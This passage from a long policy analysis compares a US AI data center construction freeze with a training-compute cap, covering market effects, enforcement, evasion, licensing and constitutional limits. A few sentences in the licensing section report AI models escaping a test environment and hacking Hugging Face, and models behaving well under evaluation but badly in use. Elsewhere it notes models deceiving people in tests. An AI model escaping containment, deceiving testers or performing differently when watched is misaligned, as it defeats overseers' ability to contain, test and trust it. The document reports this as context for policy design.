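| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% | Cloud customers, including Anthropic |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | 11% | Feeds and advertising, its own AI laboratory |
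| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% | Cloud customers, including OpenAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because they rent almost all the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, was the only major company focused solely on AI development that owned most of its computing power.

The market showed some effects of scarcity in 2026, even with construction going ahead. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that the rent for Nvidia's H200 chip had risen 160 percent since January, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Even the A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Hardware normally loses value as it ages, so owners were making the kind of gain that the example describes.

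Rents then began to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. An owner's gain from a freeze therefore depends on demand continuing to grow. If AI spending collapsed during a freeze, chips could become cheap even though nobody could build more data centers. But if demand held up, new sites could not bring rents down as they can now.

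### Landlords, tenants and unfinished sites

Google would probably be in the strongest position. According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. That half is about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. As cloud contracts expired, Google could move that capacity to its own laboratory and roughly double the laboratory's compute without installing new chips. It would lose rental income and annoy customers, so it might not move all of it.

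OpenAI's plans depend on data centers that other companies have yet to finish. Its internal forecast for 2027 might mean 12 GW of capacity by the end of that year. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected it to have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. On those figures, a freeze at the start of 2027 would leave OpenAI with at most half the capacity it had planned for the end of the year. It could shift more of its computing power to training, but Google could do the same and would start with far more.

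Companies that rent computing power risk losing it, as Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows. Anthropic agreed in May to rent Colossus 1 because it immediately needed more capacity to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Elon Musk then disclosed that the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He wrote that "if compute gets super tight", SpaceX might need the capacity back, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). A national freeze could cause such a shortage, and SpaceX owns an AI developer that competes with Anthropic.

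The companies have since expanded the arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its stock market listing puts the arrangement at up to $120.5 billion, with terms extending into 2029. Longer terms help a tenant if they also require the owner to keep supplying computing power.

Anthropic has also made large commitments to Google's cloud ($111 billion), Amazon's ($110 billion) and Microsoft's ($31 billion), according to press figures quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. A freeze would make these contracts more valuable where the chips are already running at an agreed price. But if a contract depends on an unfinished data center, Anthropic would have a claim on a supplier that could not legally deliver, and would have to bargain with companies that sell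 AI models of their own. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers could favor their own products in access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and resell its models, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out, so they would damage their own investment if they starved it of compute. But Anthropic is not very independent if it survives because the companies that supply its compute also own part of it.

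Meta would both gain and lose. It has no cloud customers to displace, so it could move chips from advertising to its AI laboratory. But it was counting on its Hyperion data center, which the bill would halt.

### Chip makers, small cloud firms, universities and start-ups

Nvidia would lose most of its American market under a strict freeze. If the law allowed upgrades, Nvidia could charge a high price for its most efficient chips, though it would sell fewer chips overall. Google would be better placed than most of Nvidia's customers because its own TPU chips make up almost four-fifths of its compute.

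Whether a small cloud firm gained from a freeze would depend on how much it had already built. CoreWeave, the best known, used this year's shortage to raise prices by 20 percent and lengthen its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. A firm with working chips could do the same under a freeze. One that had borrowed heavily for a half-built site would owe interest while the site earned nothing. It might have to sell its chips or its business to a larger company, so a freeze could concentrate ownership.

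The higher rents would fall mainly on start-ups and universities. The investor Tunguz (2026) argues in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* that a shortage makes start-ups compete on access to infrastructure rather than on how quickly they improve their products. A university with a fixed $1 million grant for compute could rent half as much computing power if rents doubled.

Small customers may also pay more for the same chips. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese-language news brief, cites a November report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to the report, SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. The new price is about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google pay, which implies small customers had been paying at least 25 percent more. The premium disappeared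 when supply loosened, so it would probably return under a freeze.

### What hospitals and taxis suggest

Many US states require a company to obtain a certificate of need before building a hospital or adding certain expensive services. Existing hospitals can often object to a rival's application. States adopted these laws largely to hold down health spending, on the theory that hospitals with empty beds find ways to fill them.

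In 1998, the economists Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan found that states with long-established programs had about 2 percent fewer hospital beds and spent about 5 percent less per person on acute care, but that total health spending was not significantly lower. Hospitals in those states had higher costs per admission and higher profits. That fits the scarcity argument, though the reduction in beds was small.

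Pennsylvania's law had protected existing hospitals by restricting new heart surgery programs. After the state let it expire in 1996, more hospitals began to offer the surgery. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad later found that patients shifted toward better surgeons, but that the cost of setting up the new programs roughly canceled out the benefit.

New York's taxi medallions, the permits that allow a car to pick up passengers on the street, are a more dramatic case. The city kept the number at 11,787 for about half a century while demand for rides grew, and by 2014 a medallion sold for more than $1 million. Many drivers rented medallions by the shift, so much of the benefit of scarcity went to the owners instead. Uber and Lyft then began offering rides in cars without medallions. By 2018 some medallions sold for under $200,000, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy near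 the peak were ruined.

A freeze on compute could create a severe shortage much sooner than limits on hospital beds or taxis, because demand for those grows slowly, while the installed stock of AI compute has been tripling each year. The moratorium bill would also stop both Google and start-ups from building, whereas a state can let an existing hospital expand while rejecting a new one. Chips also wear out, unlike taxi medallions. The taxi case is most useful as a warning about substitutes. Better algorithms or data centers abroad could reduce the value of American compute, as Uber reduced the value of medallions.

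### Would the market concentrate anyway?

Supporters of a freeze can reply that the market is concentrating without one. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that the five largest owners' share of compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. The use of compute is becoming concentrated too. In an Epoch AI illustration that extends recent growth rates, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute rises from 20 percent to about 80 percent within five years.

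A freeze would interrupt both trends, since none of these companies could expand by building. But it would also protect the leaders from new competitors, which can emerge even in a highly concentrated market. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company built its first large data center the following year. By November 2026, its owner SpaceX had the largest AI site in the world by compute. If Congress had frozen construction at the start of 2024, xAI would have had to rent from its competitors.

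Some people who want strict AI regulation might accept fewer competitors, because five companies are easier to inspect than fifty and easier to get to agree to slow down. But companies protected from competition have more money to spend on lobbying, and a government that depends on a few suppliers may hesitate to punish them. If scarcity brought the owners of existing data centers large profits, they would also have a reason to oppose the laws needed to end the freeze. That would undermine the hope that a freeze would make the industry eager for regulation.

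Another reply is that the bill's ban on upgrades would shrink the owners' advantage, because their equipment would age and they could not install better chips. But wear would do little to weaken the owners during the first few years. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old when that year ended. Accountants commonly assume that a chip lasts six years, and this year's rents for the A100 show that owners have good reason to keep old chips running longer when supply is short. Each chip that failed would also make the remaining ones more valuable.

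### Taxing the gain or sharing the capacity

Congress could tax the extra income. In the example above, a 50 percent tax on rent above the old level would raise $50 million a month and still leave the owners richer than before the freeze. Such a tax normally discourages construction, but the moratorium would already forbid it. Taxing owners that use their own chips would be harder, because they receive no rent. The government would have to estimate what their capacity would rent for, and a company like Google could dispute the estimate for years.

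In June, Sanders proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the shares of big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed an excise tax on data centers, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The fund would capture part of any gain from scarcity if it held shares in the cloud companies that own the chips as well as the laboratories that rent them. Unless Congress tied the excise tax to those gains, it would tax struggling owners as heavily as prosperous ones.

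The moratorium bill contains no such tax. Sharing the companies' wealth is one of its conditions for ending the freeze, so the owners could collect their gains throughout the freeze, and the sharing might not start until the scarcity was ending.

Access rules would address the power that large owners of computing capacity would keep under a tax. Congress could require them to rent to competitors on the same terms they give their own laboratories, and to reserve some capacity for universities. This would protect Anthropic from Google and Amazon, and start-ups from all their larger competitors. People who support a freeze to slow AI may like these rules less, because they would keep more companies competing to build stronger models.

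### What the companies say and what their interests predict

No large AI company is known to have supported a construction freeze. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, opposes one. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists political opposition to data center construction among the risks to its business and says the opposition has "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Two days after the midterm elections, Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published a "community compact" and a policy blueprint for computing campuses. OpenAI appears to be trying to make construction more acceptable to the towns involved.

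OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to oppose a freeze because both need sites that have not been built yet. The large owners' opposition is harder to explain if a freeze would make them richer. They may expect to earn more from growth than from scarcity, and the bill would strand the money they have already put into unfinished sites. They also could not know what taxes or controls Congress would demand before letting them build again. Their opposition to this bill therefore does not refute the argument that they would gain from a shortage once it began.

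A company may also serve its own interests by supporting some other way of slowing AI. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that the real reason for a slowdown could be the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI rather than safety. Anthropic does have heavy fixed costs. Reuters reported in September that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, about 80 percent of it noncancelable or payable regardless of use, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). An industry-wide slowdown could spare it from making further commitments. But Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it did not urgently need relief. A financial motive would also lead it to prefer an agreement to train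 models more slowly over a law that might stop its suppliers from finishing the data centers it has promised to pay for. Under such an agreement, it could still use those data centers.

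## A construction freeze compared with a cap on training compute

Congress could slow the training of frontier models without halting construction by setting a training-compute cap, a legal limit on the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. A construction freeze limits how many AI chips the country can run without restricting how owners use them. A cap limits only the amount of computation that goes into a single model, so companies could keep adding chips.

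### From the law to the inspector

Officials would enforce a freeze mainly by monitoring building sites. Satellite photographs show cleared land and cooling equipment, and utilities know who has asked for a large power connection. Chip upgrades inside finished buildings would be harder to detect, because an inspector would have to compare the installed chips with an earlier inventory.

Officials enforcing a cap would have to count arithmetic. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

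operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations.

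The hardware gives a second count:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If 10,000 of these chips average 40 percent of that rate, they reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A regulator could collect the developer's plan before training and the data center's records afterward, then check whether their operation counts agree. If the chips did ten times as many operations as the plan required, the developer would have to explain the difference.

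### Proposals to limit training

The best-known request came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, but no leading laboratory paused. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quotes the letter's demand that laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and its request that governments otherwise "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter did not state its limit as a number of operations, and other laboratories could not have calculated one because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret.

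The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a threshold for training compute. Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

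The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or deploy unreleased ones. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

Full staffing is an odd condition for ending a pause, because few government departments are ever fully staffed. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. The moratorium bill instead lets Congress decide when to end its freeze.

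After the pause, companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* adds that regulators would have full access to the companies' systems, staff and facilities. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. The moratorium bill has no penalties of its own.

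The permanent ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do rather than how many operations were used to train it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar dated early September, includes in its definition systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release introducing the bill, reposted in Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. This change narrows the ban, because a system that only equaled people would no longer meet that part of the definition. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

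A draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 goes further. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would also have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The low threshold makes sense as a precaution against secret training, because 16 of these chips running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

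### The two instruments side by side

On six practical tests, a strict freeze and a 10^25 cap compare as follows.

| Test | Strict construction freeze | Cap of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | No legal limit; a shortage of chips may take more than a year to matter | Stops frontier-size runs on the first day |
| Ordinary uses | Cloud computing becomes scarcer for everyone | Little effect on general computing, but updates to large models may stop |
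| Verification | Building work is easy to see; chip replacement is not | Requires records from inside data centers |
| Evasion | Calling upgrades maintenance; building sites outside the definition | Training abroad; relying on a larger model; leaving work out of the count |
| Wear as algorithms improve | Loses force, and is hard to tighten | Loses force, but officials can lower the number |
| When it ends | Few spare chips in place, then rapid building | Many chips in place, so a sudden jump is possible |

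The cap does far better on the first test. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the bill's threshold. Its figures for the chips and days OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5 imply between 12 and 56 times the threshold, again assuming 40 percent of peak speed. Even GPT-4 probably used about twice the threshold, so the 2026 bill would set a lower limit than the 2023 letter. Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, could reach the threshold in about six and a half hours.

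The last column of the table below assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year for three years. Developers would then need one twenty-seventh of the operations to get the same performance.

| Model | Training operations as a multiple of 10^25 | Same performance after three years of 3x gains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 | 0.14 |
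| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 12 to 56 | 0.5 to 2.1 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 50 | 1.9 |

If the threshold stayed the same, after three years a developer could therefore legally train a model as good as Llama 3.1, and possibly one as good as GPT-4.5. Training a model as good as Grok 4 would become legal after about three years and seven months, or two years and two months if efficiency improved 6x a year. These times are probably overestimates, because methods have already improved since Grok 4 came out.

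The V3 model, released in December 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a real example of this kind of progress. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that each token used 37 billion of the model's parameters. By the formula above, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the bill's threshold, so the bill's pause would not have stopped it. Yet V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests.

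### Banks, hospitals and chatbots

A cap would have little effect on a bank that needs more servers for payments or a hospital that wants to store more scans. It might lower their costs for a while if AI laboratories rented fewer chips for training.

People who already use AI would notice the ban on modifying large models more. A hospital that had adapted Llama 3.1 405B to summarize patient records, for example, might be unable to fine-tune it again during the pause, because Meta trained the original with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a developer found that users could get dangerous advice from its chatbot, it could add a filter but might not be allowed to retrain the model. An exemption for safety fixes would help, though officials would have to make sure that developers did not use it to add new abilities.

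Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot and would mostly affect later models. That seems right about the operations threshold, but the bill also bans systems with what Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. Researchers have already observed models deceiving people in tests, so a strict official might find that a product already on sale was illegal. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order dangerous systems to be modified, disconnected from the internet or made inoperative.

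### Checking the count and getting around it

A regulator could not enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP by watching only the largest sites. About 800 H100s, running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed, would reach the limit, and the United States has enough chips for more than 10,000 such clusters. Most of these chips are in large data centers, which would make monitoring easier, but the regulator would still need to know which customer was using them and for what.

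The data center's owner could report large customers, as banks report large cash transactions. These reports would not show whether a customer was training a model or using one to answer questions. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's parameters during training. The developer would keep its code and data, and inspectors would rerun short parts of the training to check that each part led from one snapshot to the next. These checks could confirm what a declared run had done, but finding an undeclared run would still require a good record of who had the chips.

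MIRI's governance team made a related criticism of S. 2938, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require federal testing of advanced AI. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the team calls the bill a great first step but says it should also require companies to disclose training before it begins and models before they use them internally. A cap would need disclosure before training, because inspectors can't stop a run they learn about only when the model goes on sale.

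Developers could legally evade a cap on training compute in some ways unless Congress wrote the counting rules carefully. A developer could use a powerful existing model to produce training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model's own training might stay below the cap, even though it benefited from the much larger amount of compute used to train the powerful model. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem because most of its operations go into generating attempts at a task rather than adjusting the model. A law that counted only the adjustments would miss most of the compute, but counting every operation used to produce training data would make the law very hard to apply.

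Training abroad may be the most serious loophole in a purely national cap. Developers could evade a cap within days, unlike a construction freeze, because the chips abroad are already running. Roughly 2 to 3 million H100 equivalents are in operation outside the United States and China, enough for seven to ten training runs of 10^25 operations every day. Congress could apply the cap to American companies wherever they train, but that would not bind a French or Emirati competitor.

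Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged pushback, including from the technology industry, against a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The pause would take effect even if the new department and the State Department had not yet secured the agreements they would have to pursue.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

Better algorithms weaken both a cap and a freeze, but officials can respond much more easily under a cap. To limit AI capabilities in three years to what 10^25 FLOP allows today, they would lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A strict freeze would already ban construction and upgrades, so officials could tighten it only by making owners switch off working chips.

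A lower threshold would take more work to enforce. A cluster of 100 H100s could reach 3.7 × 10^23 operations in about three and a half months. The rule would then cover many universities and small companies, and inspectors would have many more sites to visit. The industry would also lobby the secretary every year to raise the threshold.

S. 2938 would instead require testing for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. According to the bill summary site Congress Docket, officials could change by rule which systems are covered, but only with the approval of Congress. That protects developers from an overeager agency, but a slow Congress could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

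Another option is to cover equally capable models regardless of how much compute was used to train them. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* describes an early version of California's vetoed 2024 AI safety bill that did this. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that used new methods to match them with fewer, so it would have still applied as algorithms improved. However, a developer may not know how capable a model will be until it has been trained, so such a clause works better for deciding which finished models to inspect than which training runs may start.

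A cap might also lose its effect sooner than a freeze, because it leaves laboratories so much compute for research. The American stock of chips could complete 30 to 40 training runs just under the 10^25 limit every day. Researchers could use that capacity to search for more efficient methods, and would have a strong reason to. They could also give a small model much more computing time on each question. A freeze would make both uses compete for the same chips. Because more efficient algorithms could weaken a cap, MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into them. Such research would be far harder to police than a data center, and restricting it would interfere much more with ordinary science.

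### What happens when the limit ends

During a pause, developers may build up unused capacity to advance, which AI researchers call an overhang. If they suddenly used that capacity, they could make up much of the delay, and could also produce models far stronger than any that safety researchers had been able to study.

In this example, each measure lasts three years. Under the cap, companies keep buying chips to serve customers, and American computing capacity doubles each year. Under a strict freeze, capacity stays constant, but each year manufacturers store chips equal to the entire current American stock. The example also assumes that Grok 4's training run is the largest today and that laboratories keep giving their largest run the same share of their compute.

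| | After a 10^25 cap | After a strict freeze |
|---|---|---|
| American compute in operation, compared with today | 8 times | Same as today |
| Largest run just before the measure ends | Just under 10^25 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| Largest run possible with chips already in place | About 4 × 10^27 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| Largest run once owners install the stored chips | No stored chips assumed | About 2 × 10^27 |

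When the cap ended, the largest training run could grow 400-fold at once. If effective compute normally grows 15x a year, as in the earlier calculation of a freeze's effect, that jump equals about two years and two months of progress. Developers would already be using the better algorithms they found during the cap, so those algorithms would add to the jump only if they worked best at large scale.

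The overhang from a short cap would be much smaller. If capacity tripled each year, it would grow by only about 70 percent in six months, the period requested in the 2023 letter. A long cap might discourage companies from buying chips, especially if they expected Congress to renew it. But companies would still need some new hardware to serve their customers, so chips would continue to accumulate.

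After a freeze, the chips could not be used until there were data centers to hold them. The moratorium bill does not forbid developers from buying land, signing power contracts or ordering transformers in advance, so a well-prepared company might open a site within months, as xAI did with Colossus. It is less likely that manufacturers would store as many chips as the example assumes. The computing that new chips deliver per watt has recently grown about 1.4x a year, so a three-year-old chip would use nearly three times as much power as a new one for the same work. Manufacturers would probably cut production, or sell abroad if the law allowed it, and either would slow the American recovery.

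Officials could prevent most of the jump in training compute at the end of a cap by raising the limit in steps. If they tripled it every four months, the largest training run would take nearly two years to reach 4 × 10^27 operations. Researchers could test each new generation of models before developers trained the next one. A government could also end a construction freeze gradually by allowing a fixed number of new megawatts each year, but this would control the growth of computing capacity rather than the size of the next model.

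### Using a freeze and a cap together

The two measures could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A cap would stop the largest training runs immediately, while a freeze would keep companies from accumulating the chips for a sudden increase in training compute later. The freeze would also leave fewer chips for the small experiments and long computations that a cap permits. People who expect algorithms to improve quickly have the strongest reason to want both.

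Combining a construction freeze with a cap on training compute would cost more than either alone, and much of the extra cost would fall on cloud customers who never train a model. Congress could get some of the same benefit by requiring owners to register large clusters and limiting how fast the biggest ones grow. Hospitals and banks could then keep expanding their computing capacity, but officials would have to inspect computers as well as construction sites.

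If Congress passed Sanders's two bills as they stand, the department could end the training pause on its own, but the construction freeze would continue until Congress met the moratorium bill's conditions. The superintelligence bill would not fully satisfy even the condition on AI safety, because it requires approval only for advanced systems, while the moratorium bill's condition covers AI products of any size.

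### Licenses and audits

A third approach is to regulate what developers do with their models. A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Under an audit system, outsiders check the company's safety work, and the government can act on what they find.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would move from a cap to licensing when its pause ended. Other proposals would start with direct rules. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz describes model legislation from 2024 that combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, civil liability and emergency powers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days, and developers that failed to comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

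The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Obernolte has also circulated a broader draft law. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes definitions of frontier developers and independent verification organizations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful models.

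These rules can address dangers that have little to do with the size of a training run. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A construction freeze that began on the morning of the test would not have changed its security, and neither would a cap on new training, since the models already existed. A license could require stronger barriers around such a test, and an auditor could check them beforehand.

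But direct rules depend heavily on the quality of the tests. A model may behave well during an evaluation and badly in use, and an auditor paid by the developer may not want to report problems. Officials also need time to hire people who understand frontier models. That is the best argument for the superintelligence bill's plan to have developers stop first and the department then decide what they must prove before they continue.

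Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting superintelligence but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. One such approach would keep the 10^25 threshold but use it to trigger inspections instead of a halt. European Union law already treats 10^25 operations as a sign that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks, and developers above that level must notify regulators and meet extra safety duties. A miscount would then lead to an unnecessary or missed inspection rather than an unnecessary ban. But if the first inspection came after training, a developer could already have built the dangerous model.

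## Who has the legal power to impose a national freeze?

Caps, licenses and construction freezes all require federal authority. The authority for a freeze is the easiest to question, because towns, counties and states normally decide what people may build on private land. The federal government has barely regulated data centers directly. The Congressional Research Service report *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that the Energy Department has regulated the efficiency of one type of cooling equipment since 2012.

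Lawyers have published very little about the moratorium bill, S. 4214. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup links it to one report by the research service, which advises members of Congress, and that report is about water. A September report covered Congress's power over data centers in general. Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, summarized that report and noted that no court has ruled on the question. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke advised builders on contracts and financing but offered no view on whether the bill is constitutional. Much of what follows therefore applies older cases to an untested bill.

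### The commerce power

Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, and control of land use is not among them. The most useful power for imposing a freeze is the power to regulate commerce among the states. It covers the routes and means of interstate trade, such as highways and aircraft. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Congress’s Authority to Regulate Interstate Commerce*, it also covers purely local economic activity if all such activity combined substantially affects interstate commerce.

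*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) shows how far Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce reaches. Federal agents had destroyed six cannabis plants that a California patient was growing for her own use, as state law allowed. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government because Congress could reasonably conclude that home growing across the country would affect the national market, even though one patient's plants did not.

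A data center is a much easier case because its owner buys chips from abroad, borrows from national lenders and sells computing to customers in many states. A large site can also raise electricity bills in other states when it joins a shared grid. Another argument in the September report, according to Legis1, is that lower courts widely treat the internet as both a route and a means of interstate commerce, and data centers are essential to it.

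A developer probably could not defeat a federal freeze by arguing that land use is a local matter. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld federal strip-mining rules, including a duty to restore steep slopes, over Virginia mining companies' objection that Congress was regulating land. The Court has limited Congress's power over activity that is not economic, as in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. Building a data center is economic activity by any ordinary definition, even when a university does it.

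The bill before the U.S. Congress never mentions interstate commerce, and its findings consist almost entirely of warnings about AI. The Supreme Court does not require Congress to make findings about commerce, but findings on power grids and the national market for computing would make the moratorium easier to defend in court.

Another limit, the anti-commandeering rule, prevents Congress from ordering state legislatures to pass or repeal laws. The freeze itself complies because it applies to whoever is building. One condition for ending the freeze, that future AI data centers receive no government subsidies, is harder to satisfy because most states offer them tax breaks. Congress probably could not order those states to repeal the tax breaks, but it could forbid companies to accept them or make repeal a condition of federal grants that states are genuinely free to refuse.

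A later majority in Congress could also use the same power against supporters of a freeze. In 2025, the House passed a provision that would have overridden state and local limits on AI for ten years. Center for American Progress Action says part of the provision's wording would probably have applied only to data centers.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. If the regulation permanently removes every economically valuable use of the land, the government generally owes compensation automatically, under a rule the Supreme Court set in 1992.

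The Court declined to extend that rule to temporary halts in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a development plan. The owners argued that they had lost all use of their land for that time. The Court ruled 6–3 that judges must weigh the circumstances of each case, because land regains its value when a ban ends. It added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special skepticism.

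The AI freeze differs from the Tahoe halt in ways that help developers. The Tahoe halt gave the agency time to finish a plan, whereas the freeze would last until Congress agreed on laws about jobs, wealth and AI safety, which might never happen. Many AI developers would also have half-finished buildings and lenders expecting payment, while the Tahoe owners mostly wanted to build homes on empty lots.

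But the freeze is much narrower in that it bans only one kind of building. The owner could still use the land for a warehouse, a factory, or a conventional data center that met neither of the bill's tests. Claims of an automatic taking would therefore usually fail, even if the freeze became permanent.

That leaves the test from *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York City stopped a railroad company from building an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. Courts consider the economic loss, how much the rule upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. The railroad lost, partly because it could keep using the station as before.

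Suppose a freeze stops a 200 MW site that is half built. Epoch AI's typical costs imply about $2.8 billion for such a site without its computing hardware, so assume the owner has spent $1.4 billion and could have sold the project for that much the day before the freeze. If a buyer would now pay $350 million for it as a warehouse, the owner has lost 75 percent. That loss may not entitle the owner to compensation, because the *Penn Central* opinion cited earlier cases in which owners lost 75 percent or more and received none.

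The loss is smaller if the freeze is known in advance to end after two years, because the owner can wait and the main cost is the delay. At 8 percent interest, tying up $1.4 billion for two years costs about $230 million, or 17 percent of the site's value. An open-ended freeze therefore increases the government's legal risk as well as its bargaining power with the industry.

The developers' best argument would be that they had good reason to expect to finish, as a company would if it had every permit and was already pouring concrete. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes state cases in which owning land and holding a permit were not enough for a takings claim, but physical construction made one viable. The argument would be weaker for anyone who started after the bill had become a serious prospect. The claim would be weaker still for the owner of a working data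 center who was barred only from installing newer chips, because the site would keep earning money, probably more than before.

The character of the action favors the government, since the bill sets a general rule for an entire industry rather than seizing one company's land. Developers could answer that the bill makes construction depend on matters unrelated to their buildings, such as retraining workers. According to *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, a law firm's guide, takings arguments are stronger when a moratorium is applied selectively or is effectively a ban. No lawyer appears to have published an analysis of how a court would apply the test to this bill.

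The government has avoided paying compensation even after closing working businesses. In 1942, the War Production Board, which ran the wartime economy, shut nonessential gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing. The Court relied heavily on wartime conditions, however, so a peacetime Congress could not count on the same result.

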